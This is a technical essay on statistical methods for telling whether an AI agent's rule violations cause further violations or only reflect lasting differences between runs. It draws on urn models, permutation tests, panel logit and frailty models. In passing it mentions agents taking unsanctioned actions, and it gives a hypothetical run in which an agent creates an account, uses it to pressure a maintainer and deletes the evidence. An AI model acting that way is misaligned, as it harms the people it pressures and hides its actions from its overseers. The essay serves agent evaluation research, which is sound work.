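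The agreement extends to every sequence of any length. Consider a particular sequence of n steps with k violations. In the urn, the probabilities at successive steps are fractions whose denominators are 10, 11, 12 and so on up to n + 9. The numerators for the violations are 1, 2, …, k, because each violation adds a red ball, and the numerators for the clean steps are 9, 10, …, n − k + 8. The product of all the fractions is

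9 × k! × (n − k + 8)! / (n + 9)!.

In the mixture, a run with hazard p produces the same sequence with probability p^k (1 − p)^(n−k). Averaging over the Beta(1, 9) density gives

∫ p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) × 9(1 − p)⁸ dp = 9 × k! × (n − k + 8)! / (n + 9)!,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The two expressions are equal for every n and k. For instance, a violation followed by a clean step and another violation has probability 1/10 × 9/11 × 2/12 in the urn, or 0.0136, and the mixture gives 0.0136 as well. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the general version, in which any starting numbers of balls and any fixed number added after each draw correspond to some Beta distribution.

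An analyst with a million runs from each process would therefore see the same counts, the same rates after each history and the same gaps between violations, apart from sampling noise. No statistical test on these logs can tell the processes apart, because each possible log has the same probability under both.

The same mathematics appears where past outcomes aren't expected to matter. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) fits beta-binomial models to 16 language models that each attempted 99 coding problems five times. Its formula for the chance that a model succeeds on every attempt is the urn's formula for drawing red every time. The formula would be the same if each success made the next more likely, but a model that starts each attempt afresh can't build on its earlier successes, so differences between problems are the natural explanation. The fitted curves put most of their weight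 near 0 and 1, so a model tends to solve a given problem nearly always or nearly never.

### De Finetti's theorem

In the urn model, the probability of a sequence depends on how many violations it contains but not on when they occur. A three-step sequence with two violations has probability 0.0136 whether the clean step comes first, second or last. Statisticians call such a sequence exchangeable.

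By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, any exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no outcomes that could continue indefinitely has exactly the same probabilities as a mixture of sequences with constant hazards. The theorem does not show how the sequence came about, since an account in terms of constant, unequal hazards exists even where the real mechanism is reinforcement. For the urn that adds one ball at a time, *Some arithmetic properties of Pólya's urn* (2021) uses the theorem to show that the matching distribution of hazards is a Beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls.

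Early in a run, one extra ball noticeably changes the share of red balls in the urn. After a thousand draws, one more ball hardly matters, and the share settles near a fixed value. That value differs from urn to urn because of luck in the early draws. *Initialization and Curing Policies for Polya Contagion Networks* (2020) gives the distribution of the limit, which is Beta(1, 9) for an urn that starts with 1 red and 9 white balls. The urns therefore develop, through their draws, the same lasting differences that the runs in the mixture have from the start.

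One of the tests Heckman suggests is to compare an individual's rate of events in different parts of a long history and treat a change as evidence of state dependence. This test cannot distinguish the strict urn from the mixture. The hazard in the strict urn does change, mostly early on, but the observed rates differ between early and late steps exactly as much as they do by chance in the mixture. Heckman acknowledges this exception in a note. He credits Bates and Neyman with the insight that individual histories cannot separate the two explanations when both colours add the same number of balls, but can when the numbers differ, as long as nothing else alters the urns.

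If only violations add a ball, a violation followed by a clean step has probability 1/10 × 9/11, or 0.082, while a clean step followed by a violation has probability 9/10 × 1/10, or 0.090. No mixture of constant hazards can produce this difference, because any such mixture makes the two orders equally likely.

How much the impossibility result matters for agents depends on how clean steps affect later ones. If an agent treats its past violations as precedents, it may treat its past refusals the same way, so that each kind of step becomes more likely after it occurs. An exact balance between these two effects would be a coincidence. But near that balance, the order of violations gives little evidence of state dependence, and an analyst could need a very large number of runs to detect it. So a test that finds no effect of order is weak evidence against true state dependence.

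Even a clear effect of order establishes true state dependence only if lasting differences between runs are differences in constant hazards. If hazards can vary within a run, an analyst could explain any logs without state dependence by assuming that each run was bound from the start to violate at exactly the steps where it did. Few people would believe this of an agent, but milder versions are realistic, such as a task that gets harder in its second half. Torgovitsky faced the same problem with employment histories.

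### Information that separates the two

Economists have often filled in missing information by assuming a particular form of dependence, and their estimates vary with the form they assume. Keane and Sauer (2010), in *A Computationally Practical Simulation Estimation Algorithm for Dynamic Panel Data Models*, studied whether married women in the United States worked, using a survey that skipped several years. A model that let a woman's whole work history affect her current choice fitted the data substantially better than one that used only her previous employment status. It also implied far less state dependence and gave more weight to education, young children and the husband's income. They call it a Pólya model, but unlike a strict Pólya urn, it allows for lasting differences between women as well as effects of the past.

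An evaluator can do better by collecting data for which the urn and the mixture predict different results. The table gives the predictions for an urn that starts with 1 red and 9 white balls and for a mixture whose hazards follow a Beta(1, 9) distribution. It assumes that, in the mixture, a run's starting conditions fix its hazard.

| What the evaluator examines | Hazard in the urn | Hazard in the mixture |
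|---|---|---|
| Step 2, after a violation in the log | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| Step 2, after a clean step in the log | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| Step 1 of a second run from the same start, if the first run violated at step 1 | 0.100 | 0.182 |
| Step 2, after a random disturbance that raises the hazard at step 1 to 0.50 | 0.136 | 0.100 |
| Step 2, after the evaluator forces a violation at step 1 | 0.182 | 0.100 |
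| Step 2, after the evaluator forces a clean step 1 | 0.091 | 0.100 |

Repeated starts work because two runs with the same prone prompt share its hazard, whereas two urns share only their starting balls. Repeated starts fail if the proneness comes from a misreading that each run makes or avoids independently after it starts. Both columns would then show 0.100, and the evaluator would have to restart runs from a point after the misreading.

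A measured covariate, such as the prompt version, can also help distinguish the two explanations. If it accounts for all the differences in hazard between runs, then among runs with the same version, the mixture predicts the same violation rate after a violation as after a clean step, while the urn still predicts a gap. If it accounts for only some of the differences, the mixture predicts a gap too, so a remaining gap doesn't prove that violations cause further violations.

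The disturbance could be a brief tool failure that tempts the agent to break a rule at step 1 and ends before step 2. If the failure leaves no other trace, such as an error message still in the context, it can affect step 2 only through what the agent did at step 1. This test needs many runs because the disturbance changes what the agent does at step 1 in only some of them. With these hazards, an evaluator would need about 1,240 runs with the disturbance and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the urn's effect at the 5% significance level. Forcing a violation at step 1 in one group and a clean step in the other would reduce that to about 220 runs per group.

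## Testing the order of violations within runs

The order of violations in a log provides information beyond their count. If a run's hazard is constant and earlier violations don't affect later ones, violations are equally likely to fall anywhere in the run. An analyst can test this by checking whether they bunch together more than chance would produce. Because the test compares violations only within the same run, a lasting difference between runs, such as a misleading prompt, cannot cause a positive result.

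### The permutation test

Suppose a run of ten steps contains three violations, which can be ordered in 120 ways. If the hazard is a constant p throughout the run, each ordering has the same probability, p³(1 − p)⁷. A prone run and a careful run that each have three violations are therefore equally likely to show any particular ordering. The three violations are consecutive in 8 of the 120 orderings, so chance alone would make them consecutive in 6.7% of such runs.

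A convenient measure of bunching is the number of adjacent pairs, counted as violations that directly follow another violation. Three violations in ten steps can be ordered in 120 ways, of which 8 have two adjacent pairs, 56 have one pair and 56 have none, for an average of 0.6. Across all orderings, k violations in n steps average k(k − 1)/n adjacent pairs. A permutation test compares the observed number with its distribution over all orderings. When there are too many orderings to list, a computer shuffles the steps a few thousand times instead.

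To combine runs, the analyst adds up their adjacent pairs and shuffles each run separately, so that no violation moves from one run to another.

| Run | Steps | Violations | Adjacent pairs | Average by chance | Probability of at least as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 6.7% |
| B | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 20% |
| C | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 100% |
| All three | 40 | 7 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.8% |

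Together, these runs would be unusual if each run had a constant hazard, although no single run is remarkable. Shuffling all seven violations across the 40 steps would be a mistake, because a difference in hazard between the runs would then count as evidence of bunching.

Runs with fewer than two violations contribute nothing to this measure, which is a serious loss when violations are rare. If most of Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions in the AISI evaluation fell in one run and the other eight runs had one each, only the first of these would provide information about order.

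Basketball researchers have long used such tests to check whether players shoot in streaks. Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, show that only permutation tests control the rate of false positives exactly. They also distinguish the claim that at least one player departs from randomness from the claim that players in general do. In the best-known experiment, only one of 26 shooters was consistently streaky after they corrected for the number of tests. That shooter made 16 shots in a row just after missing 15 of 18, and the evidence against randomness seemed to be confined to that one person. An evaluator who finds bunching across a set of runs should likewise check whether the result holds without the most bunched run.

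Ritzwoller and Romano concluded that the basketball experiments were too small to detect realistic amounts of streakiness, and agent evaluations may often be too small as well. In World B, the imaginary population of 20-step runs, the first violation permanently raises the hazard from 0.015 to 0.20. By a normal approximation, an evaluator who counts adjacent pairs would need about 640 such runs for an 80% chance of detecting this effect with a one-sided test at the 5% level. The test needs that many runs, even though the effect is large, because the hazard is constant after the first violation and the later violations fall in no particular pattern. A measure that suits this form of dependence, such as the number of clean steps before the first violation, could detect the effect with fewer runs, provided the analyst chooses it before seeing the logs.

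### The conditional logit test

A permutation test shows whether violations bunch, but it doesn't estimate how much one violation changes the hazard of the next. For that the analyst needs a model, and the usual one is the logit model with a lagged outcome:

log[h_t / (1 − h_t)] = α + γV_{t−1}.

Each run has its own α, which is high for a prone run, and γ is the effect of a violation at the previous step. The statistician David Cox and the economist Gary Chamberlain showed that some comparisons between sequences remove α altogether. Write 1 for a violation and 0 for a clean step, and compare 1100 with 1010. Given the violation at step 1, their probabilities are

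P(1100) = e^(α+γ) / [(1 + e^(α+γ))² (1 + e^α)]

P(1010) = e^α / [(1 + e^(α+γ))² (1 + e^α)].

The probability of 1100 divided by that of 1010 is e^γ, whatever α is, and the same holds for 0011 and 0101. If 60 runs show 1100 or 0011 and 30 show 1010 or 0101, the estimate of e^γ is 2, with a 95% interval from about 1.3 to 3.1. At that estimate, a violation would double the odds of another at the next step, raising a hazard of 0.01 to about 0.02 and one of 0.30 to about 0.46.

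The other 12 four-step sequences don't help estimate γ, so the method uses little of the data. *True Versus Spurious State Dependence in Firm Performance* (Kaiser and Kongsted, 2004) applied it to whether West German firms exported. The 2,524 observations on 459 firms yielded only 114 usable sequences. The estimate of γ was 2.5 with a standard error of 1.7, too imprecise to exclude zero. A model that assumed a particular distribution for the differences between firms gave 2.7 with a standard error of 0.4, but that precision depends on the assumption.

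Honoré and Kyriazidou (2000), in *Panel Data Discrete Choice Models with Lagged Dependent Variables*, extended the comparison to conditions that change during a run. They used only four-step sequences in which the measured conditions are the same at the third and fourth steps. An evaluator could use this method to account for whether a tool was working. The method cannot include a separate effect for each step number. It also assumes that chance disturbances are independent over time, which Honoré and Kyriazidou call a weakness.

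It also assumes that past outcomes do not change the measured conditions. This is often false for agents, since a violation can cause the error message or locked file that the agent meets next. *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Processes and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Shin, 2025) studies a condition that takes a few distinct values and responds to past outcomes. Conditional likelihood, the method behind these comparisons, cannot recover the effect of such a condition, but it can still recover γ with data from at least three periods after the initial one.

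Later methods also waste less data. Honoré and Weidner's *Moment Conditions for Dynamic Panel Logit Models with Fixed Effects* (2020) derives equations that hold for every value of α and do not require conditions to match across steps. Bartolucci, Nigro and Pigini's *Testing for state dependence in binary panel data with individual covariates* (2013) offers a simpler test that compares sequences with the same total and allows for effects of step number. Pigini describes an R package, cquad, for evaluators who want to try these models.

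### Other reasons for violations to bunch

Both tests can give a positive result even when violations have no effect on later ones, because a run's hazard may change for other reasons. For example, an agent might spend ten steps reading files, with a hazard of 0.02, and then ten steps editing them, with a hazard of 0.30. Such runs average 0.82 adjacent pairs of violations, but shuffling all 20 steps gives an average of only 0.47. Shuffling only within each phase removes the problem. But if a violation is what moves the agent from reading to editing, this also hides part of a real effect.

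Slow changes in a hidden condition, like those in Heckman's urns with random exchange, are harder to handle. If the log records the change, as it may for a tool failure, the analyst can include it in the model. An unrecorded change, such as a working assumption that the agent adopts at step 8 and drops at step 15, produces the same cluster of violations that would appear if the first violation had made later ones more likely.

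As with counts, one plan can show up as several violations. Suppose the three consecutive violations in run A were creating an account, using it to pressure a maintainer and deleting the evidence. These may reflect one decision. If they are counted as one violation, the run has one violation in eight steps and no adjacent pairs, so it provides no evidence of bunching.

The rule for ending runs also affects the test. Suppose a monitor halts each run at its second violation. If the second violation comes at step 10 and the hazard is constant, the first is equally likely to fall at any of the nine earlier steps, so the two are adjacent 11% of the time. A permutation test that doesn't account for the halting rule shuffles both violations over all ten steps, which makes them adjacent 20% of the time. With that higher baseline, the test could miss real bunching.

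A negative result has its own blind spot, since neither test can detect state dependence of the strict Pólya kind.

### Bias in short runs

If we calculate how often a violation follows another violation in each run and then average these rates over runs, the average will be too low even when every step is independent. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) proved this in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, and four flips of a fair coin show the effect. Of the 16 possible sequences, 14 have at least one flip that follows a head. The share of heads among the flips that follow a head, averaged over these 14 sequences, is 17/42, or about 0.405, instead of 0.5.

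The bias comes from giving every sequence the same weight. HHHH has three flips that follow a head and TTHT has only one, yet each counts once in the average. Pooling the flips gives the right answer, since 12 of the 24 flips that follow a head across all 16 sequences are heads.

Agents' runs are longer than four steps, but their violations are rarer. For 20-step runs with a constant hazard of 0.10, the within-run violation rate averages 0.068 after a violation and 0.105 after a clean step. This bias hides bunching, and an analyst could conclude that agents become more careful after a violation even though the hazard is constant. Pooling steps across runs would remove the bias if all runs had the same hazard. When hazards differ, pooling exaggerates bunching because it brings back the spurious dependence of the two-type example. A permutation test that shuffles steps within each run avoids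 both problems because the shuffled data have the same bias as the observed data.

In 1985, Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky found no evidence of streaks in basketball shooting, and psychologists treated belief in the "hot hand" as an illusion for three decades. Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for the bias and found significant streaks in the same data. Ritzwoller and Romano later found that this evidence rests on one shooter, which makes the general claim less secure, but the original calculation was still biased.

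### Departures from the usual tool path

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, reports some of the most direct evidence that an agent's departures from a normal course follow one another. Lee analyzed 7,003 runs of Toolathlon, a benchmark of office and software tasks, in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each. For each task, Lee defined the usual tools as those used in more than half of the successful runs by other model families, and counted a call to any other tool as off the path. Such a call is not a rule violation, nor is it necessarily an error.

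The analysis of successive calls used only cases in which a model succeeded at a task in at least one run and failed in at least one other. Across 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls, a call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the path if the previous one was, with a 95% interval from 20.2 to 25.2. The baseline rate was 18.1%. The regression was

O(i, t+1) = a(i) + β O(i, t) + chance,

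where O is 1 for an off-path call and a(i) is a separate intercept for each run. It therefore controls for the run itself, and so also for the model and the task, which do not change within a run. A run that was more prone to unusual tools from beginning to end could not produce the result.

Short-run bias doesn't explain the 22.7-point correlation within runs either. Giving each run its own intercept pushes β downwards, for the same reason that averages within runs are too low. With about 23 pairs per run, the bias would be around five points, so the true correlation is probably somewhat larger.

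But the regression does not control for changes within a run, and tool use often comes in stretches for ordinary reasons. An agent that opens a spreadsheet program is likely to call it several times before moving on. If that program is outside the usual set, every call is off-path, although the agent made only one choice. Lee also reports that agents retry the same failed tool after about 47% of errors, so an off-path call that fails often leads to another. β was 20.7 points in successful runs and 24.7 in failed ones, so most of the association is present even when the run succeeds. This fits ordinary stretches of work at least as well as it fits compounding mistakes.

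In one example from the study, two runs of the model GLM-4.6 made the same first five calls on a task about a GitHub milestone. One then finished the task, while the other switched to a different tool for fetching web pages and made 32 further off-path calls. Lee presents this as compounding drift, but the agent could equally have made one bad choice and kept acting on it. Repeating the regression with each series of calls to the same tool counted as one event would be a useful check.

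Lee argues against a single early mistake as the cause of failure because successful and failed runs look alike in the first half. Lee compares the runs by how much the tools used so far overlap with the usual set, scored from 0 to 1.

| Share of the run completed | Successful minus failed runs | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.002 | 0.74 |
| 25% | +0.011 | 0.12 |
| 50% | +0.012 | 0.09 |
| 75% | +0.015 | 0.043 |
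| 100% | +0.039 | below 0.0001 |

The data show that much of the gap arises in the last quarter, but not that it was absent in the first half. The gap at the halfway point has a 95% interval of −0.002 to 0.026, but it is nearly as large as the gap at 75%, which Lee counts as significant.

Even a gap of zero would not exclude an early cause, because an agent can misread a task long before it picks a different tool. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude trace the origin of the fault in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median distance from fault to visible symptom was 67% of the run. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan or policy that restoring an earlier state would replay. These are a language model's judgments about failed runs only, so they don't give the rate of early faults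 in general. They do show why similar early tool use is weak evidence that agents understood the task similarly at that stage.

Two other checks support Lee's case less than they seem to. Within the same model and task, runs that began with a less common first tool succeeded 51.3% of the time, so the first call did not predict the outcome, but this does not rule out other early differences. Lee also found that runs that left the path early already had lower overlap before leaving than runs that left it late. Lee interprets this as gradual drift, but one would also expect it if some runs were on a different course from the start. Part of the difference may also be arithmetic, since an agent that leaves early has had fewer calls in which to use the usual tools.

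Lee acknowledges that an unmeasured difference between runs could affect both tool use and success, and proposes branching runs at the 75% point to test this. The paper estimates that restarting the worst third of runs at that point would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points, but this estimate comes from a model rather than from actual restarts.

### Recovery from earlier errors

An agent that corrects an error might also become better at correcting the next one, which would be a helpful kind of state dependence. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents that used computers and websites. The agents recovered from 725 of the errors, or 52%, without outside help. To see whether recovery carried over, the researchers paired each error that an agent had recovered from with every later error in the same run. The agents recovered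 from the later error in 76.0% of the 200 pairs with errors of the same type, and in 47.5% of the 413 pairs with errors of different types.

They suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. But every pair begins with a recovery, so the analysis has no comparison with runs where the agent failed to recover from the earlier error. It also doesn't control for the run, the model or the task. On desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 45.6%, so pairs that begin with a recovery will contain more runs by the better model.

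Counting by pairs adds to this. If an agent makes six errors in a run and recovers from each before the next, the run contributes 15 pairs, all favourable. A run with one recovery followed by one lasting error contributes a single unfavourable pair. The same-type figure has a further problem, because repeated failures before a recovery count as one error. An agent can usually repeat an error as a separate event only if it recovered the first time. Same-type pairs will therefore tend to involve errors that are easy to correct, such as typing in the wrong field.

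Among same-type pairs where the agent recovered both times, the later recovery took no more steps than the earlier one in 79.4% of cases. This comparison stays within a run, but it counts ties as favourable, and with a median recovery time of two or three steps, ties are probably common. If order made no difference and 59% of the pairs were tied, the figure would be the same. A fairer test would leave out the ties and count how often the later recovery was faster, which should be half the time if experience has no effect.

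## Fitting mixture and frailty models

Tests of order cancel out lasting differences between runs, but they discard most of the data. Mixture and frailty models estimate those differences together with the effect of earlier violations, using every run, including those without violations. However, the analyst has to assume how hazards vary between runs, and the estimated effect of a violation can depend heavily on that assumption.

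### Finite mixtures of run types

The simplest model supposes that runs belong to a few hidden types. Type k makes up a share π_k of all runs and has its own intercept α_k in the logit model with a lagged violation:

log[h_t / (1 − h_t)] = α_k + γV_{t−1}.

The probability of one run's log, called its likelihood, is then

L = Σ_k π_k ∏_t h_t^{V_t} (1 − h_t)^{1−V_t}.

If a run is of type k, the probability of its log is the product of the hazard at every violation and one minus the hazard at every clean step. The analyst multiplies each run's likelihood L over all runs and searches for the shares, intercepts and γ that maximize the result. Differences between the intercepts represent spurious state dependence, and γ represents true state dependence.

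A one-type model can account for clustering only through γ. Such a model fitted to the first two steps of the earlier two-type example would imply that a violation multiplies the odds of another by 8.3, although the true effect is zero. With longer logs and a second type, the estimate of γ would settle near zero. Using too few types therefore biases the estimate of γ upwards, and analysts should add types until predictions on held-out runs stop improving.

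A fitted mixture also gives the probability that a run is prone. In the two-type example, a 20-step run with two violations has a 16% chance of being prone, because a prone run would usually have about six. With three violations, the chance is 89%. The analyst can then check whether the runs that look prone share a prompt version or an early misreading. A shared feature like this would be better evidence that the type is real than a good statistical fit.

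### Random effects and the first recorded step

A random-effects model gives each run its own intercept α, drawn from a continuous distribution, usually a normal one with mean zero and variance σ². In the probit version the hazard is

h_t = Φ(a + γV_{t−1} + α),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The likelihood of one run is

L = ∫ ∏_t Φ[(a + γV_{t−1} + α)(2V_t − 1)] g(α) dα,

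where g is the density of α. The factor 2V_t − 1 is 1 for a violation and −1 for a clean step, so the same expression covers both. The variance σ² stands for spurious state dependence and γ for true state dependence. Measured conditions, such as the prompt version, can be added next to a.

Leaving out the random effect can greatly inflate the estimate of state dependence. For married women aged 45 to 59, Heckman estimated the effect of recent work on present work as 0.136 in a model that allowed for unmeasured differences between them and 1.46 in one that did not.

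The likelihood also requires a value for the outcome before the first step. If the log begins at the first step where a violation was possible, V_0 is zero for every run. But if the log begins later, the first recorded outcome already reflects how prone the run is. In the two-type example, runs with a violation at step 1 are much more likely to be prone than runs without one. An analyst who starts the model at step 2, takes V_1 as given and assumes that α has the same distribution in both groups will attribute this difference to γ. Economists call this the initial-conditions problem.

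Arulampalam and Stewart (2008), in *Simplified Implementation of the Heckman Estimator of the Dynamic Probit Model*, used simulated data to measure the bias from treating the first recorded outcome as given. They simulated 200 individuals for 25 periods before recording began, then recorded four periods. The true γ was 0.5. A random-effects probit that took the first recorded outcome as given produced an average estimate of 1.37, and a test at the 5% level rejected the true value in 98% of the simulated data sets.

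Heckman's solution is to add a separate equation for the first recorded outcome, which depends on the same α:

P(V_1 = 1 | α) = Φ(c + θα).

The likelihood becomes

L = ∫ Φ[(c + θα)(2V_1 − 1)] ∏_{t≥2} Φ[(a + γV_{t−1} + α)(2V_t − 1)] g(α) dα.

If θ is zero, the first outcome carries no information about the run's proneness, and the simpler model is safe.

The economist Jeffrey Wooldridge proposed modelling α given the first outcome instead. In the simplest case α = c₀ + c₁V_1 + e, where e is a normal variable unrelated to V_1, and c₀ merges with a. The likelihood is then

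L = ∫ ∏_{t≥2} Φ[(a + γV_{t−1} + c₁V_1 + e)(2V_t − 1)] g(e) de.

The analyst adds the first recorded outcome as a variable at every later step. Its coefficient, c₁, accounts for the fact that runs starting with a violation tend to be more prone to violations, so γ measures the effect of the previous step.

In the same simulations, Heckman's method overestimated γ by about 12% and Wooldridge's by about 4%, though Wooldridge's estimates were slightly less accurate overall because they varied more. With either method, a 5% test rejected the true value about as often as it should, but when there were only two periods after the first recorded one, it did so in 14–18% of data sets. Arulampalam and Stewart found no method that was best throughout. On real data about unemployment among British men, they estimated the effect of being unemployed the year before as 1.35 when they took the first outcome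 as given, 0.79 with Heckman's method and 0.85 with Wooldridge's.

An evaluator can usually avoid the problem by keeping the whole log. The problem still arises when monitoring begins partway through a run, when an agent resumes from a summary of an earlier session, or when its memory persists between tasks. It also arises if the analyst drops the first step because there is no previous step to compare it with.

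### Gamma frailty and the number of past violations

A frailty model multiplies the hazard by a hidden constant Z, so that h_t = Z b_t, where b_t is a baseline shared by all runs. The usual choice for Z is a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive numbers, with mean 1 and variance v. If violations are rare at any single step, the likelihood of a run with m violations is close to

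L = [∏ b_t over the steps with violations] × v^m Γ(m + 1/v) / Γ(1/v) × (1 + vB)^{−(m + 1/v)},

where B is the sum of b_t over the run and Γ extends the factorial to fractions. With a constant baseline, this is the model of unequal but constant liabilities that Greenwood and Yule fitted to factory accidents.

The model has no parameter for true state dependence, so v absorbs all the clustering. Given m violations so far, the predicted hazard at the next step is

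b_t (1 + vm) / (1 + vB),

with B now summed over the steps already taken. If v is 2, the first violation triples the prediction, because it is evidence of a high Z. As with the beta-binomial model, a version of Pólya's urn gives the same formula, so a large v is no evidence against true state dependence.

To allow for both explanations, Box-Steffensmeier and De Boef, in *Repeated events survival models*, combine a frailty with a separate baseline for each successive event. Applied to agents, the hazard of a run waiting for its kth violation is

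h_t = Z b_k(d) e^{βx},

where d is the number of steps since the last violation, or since the start if there has been none, and x is a measured condition. The likelihood is

L = ∫ ∏_t h_t^{V_t} (1 − h_t)^{1−V_t} g(Z) dZ.

The variance of Z represents lasting differences between runs. Under true state dependence, the baselines b_1, b_2 and b_3 differ, or b_2 and later baselines change with the time since the last violation.

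The frailty term is essential. In 20-step runs of the two-type example, the average hazard is 1.6% before any violation, 6.2% after one and 23.6% after two. Fitting separate baselines without a frailty term would wrongly attribute this fifteenfold rise to the violations.

Box-Steffensmeier and De Boef designed the model mainly to estimate the effects of treatments and policies correctly when events recur. They use a method in which each event contributes the ratio

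Z_i e^{βx_i} / Σ_j Z_j e^{βx_j},

where i is the individual with the event and the sum covers everyone who was waiting for an event with the same number and had waited at least as long. The baselines b_k cancel, so the analyst can estimate β without specifying them. Someone who wants to know whether violations cause violations has to estimate the baselines afterwards and compare them.

Simulations in *Event dependence and heterogeneity in duration models* show that the model can separate the two sources of clustering. *Analyzing the Robustness of Semi-Parametric Duration Models* (2017) varied the sample size, the number of events and the share of incomplete histories, and found that the model outperformed other standard methods. Agent logs may be harder to analyse because later violations are scarce. In 1,000 runs of the two-type example, about 264 would have a first violation but only 97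 would have a third, nearly all of them prone runs.

### Hidden types that change during a run

In the models so far, a run keeps its type or frailty to the end. A hidden Markov model lets the type change. The run starts in type z with probability δ(z), moves from type z to type z′ with probability A(z, z′) at each step, and has a hazard p(z) while it is in type z. Its likelihood is

L = Σ δ(z_1) ∏_{t≥2} A(z_{t−1}, z_t) ∏_t p(z_t)^{V_t} [1 − p(z_t)]^{1−V_t},

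where the sum covers every possible sequence of types. With two types and 20 steps there are about a million sequences, but a program can add them up one step at a time. If the types never change, this is the finite mixture again, with γ = 0.

The model suits cases such as an agent adopting a working assumption partway through a run and later dropping it. The clustering is still spurious as long as changes of type don't depend on violations. To include true state dependence, the analyst can let A take different values after a violation than after a clean step. If an agent tends to move into the high-hazard type just after its first violation, the estimates would then reflect that.

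Correlations at different distances help distinguish the models. Suppose the correlation between violations at neighbouring steps is 0.20. If runs have constant but different hazards, the correlation is also 0.20 for steps further apart. If all runs are alike and only the last step matters, it falls to 0.04 at two steps, the square of 0.20. A hidden Markov model with two types gives a value between these. Heckman used the same reasoning for unmeasured influences on women's work. The correlation between these influences was about 0.92 in neighbouring years and 0.85 over two years, which is about the square of 0.92, so the influences appeared to fade instead of being permanent. But a real, slowly fading effect of earlier violations on later ones could produce similar correlations.

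When Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues modelled long series of benchmark answers in this way, they chose the number of hidden conditions by how well each version predicted new outcomes. They set the starting probabilities equal for all conditions instead of estimating them. An analyst of violations would do better to estimate them, because a run that starts in the high-hazard condition and seldom leaves it corresponds to a prone run in the other models.

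### Selection among the runs that stay clean

In the two-type example, the hazard of a first violation falls only because prone runs drop out of the comparison. The table follows 1,000 runs from this example.

| Step | Prone runs still clean | Other runs still clean | Hazard of a first violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 900 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 70 | 891 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 24 | 865 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 4 | 822 | 0.011 |
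| 20 | 0.1 | 744 | 0.010 |

By step 10, prone runs are only 0.5% of those still clean, so the average is close to the hazard of the others.

Many analyses of agents do not rule out this kind of selection. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) ran 84,540 episodes in which an agent could take a small reward and end the episode, or wait 20 steps for a larger one. Taking the small reward broke no rule. They fitted a logit model with a separate effect for each step and each experimental condition but no frailty term, so unmeasured differences between episodes would make the hazard of taking the small reward seem to fall over time.

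The agents' stated reasons also changed. Among agents that gave in during the first six steps, 42.6% cited impulse or craving, compared with 16.0% of those that gave in during the last six. Selection probably explains part of this change, though agents may also reason differently as they wait. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B tended to give in early, and impulse was their most common reason. As their episodes dropped out, the remaining failures came increasingly from models that cited costs and benefits.

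The hazard of a first violation, whatever its shape, is not evidence of true state dependence, because no earlier violation could have caused it. An evaluation that halts each run at its first violation therefore cannot show whether violations lead to further violations.

### Success rates across tasks of different lengths

The same problem affects a well-known measure of AI progress. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, plots how often an agent completes a task against how long the task takes a human. The success rate falls as tasks get longer, but less and less steeply. Several analysts inferred that an agent's hazard of failing declines as it works through a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) proves that the curve cannot support this conclusion.

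These data are about task failures, not rule violations, and the frailty Z is a property of the task. A hard task has a high Z in every run, whereas an agent's misreading of a rule affects only the run where it happens. The reasoning about selection is still the same.

Suppose that every task has a constant hazard, but that hazards differ between tasks according to an exponential distribution. The share of tasks of length t that the agent completes is then

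S(t) = 1 / (1 + t/h),

where h is the length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is one hour, the agent completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 33% of two-hour tasks and 25% of three-hour tasks. It seems to fail half the time in the first hour, a third of the time in the second and a quarter in the third, though no task becomes safer as it goes on.

METR fits a more general curve, S(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β], in which a smaller β means a gentler fall. Zhao shows that whenever β is at most 1, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce the curve exactly. More generally, each task's cumulative hazard can grow as t^k, where the hazard rises over time if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. Some distribution of difficulty reproduces the curve for any k of at least β, so the hazard could even be rising within every task. A perfectly measured curve therefore sets a lower limit on k but no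 upper limit.

Repeated runs of the same task provide the missing information. Zhao cites a finding by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs were independent, about 60% would be expected. Tasks that take humans the same time therefore seem to differ widely in difficulty for an agent, and a frailty represents this difference. More agreement means that differences between tasks explain more of the gentle slope, so the success rate for any one task must fall more steeply.

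A doubling argument makes this exact. A task with frailty Z and baseline hazard H(t), added up over length t, has a success probability of e^{−ZH(t)}. Two independent runs both succeed with probability

e^{−ZH(t)} × e^{−ZH(t)} = e^{−2ZH(t)}.

This is the chance that one run would succeed on a task with the same frailty and twice the accumulated hazard. If the hazard is constant, doubling the accumulated hazard means doubling the length, so two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run succeeds on a two-hour task. If H(t) grows as t^k, the matching length is 2^{1/k} times the original. The table applies this to a curve with β = 0.8, at the length where a single run succeeds half the time.

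| Shape k | Hazard within each task | Matching length for one run | Both runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Falls | 2.4 times as long | 33% |
| 1 | Constant | 2 times as long | 36% |
| 2 | Rises | 1.4 times as long | 43% |

The three versions have the same single-run curve, so only the repeated runs distinguish them.

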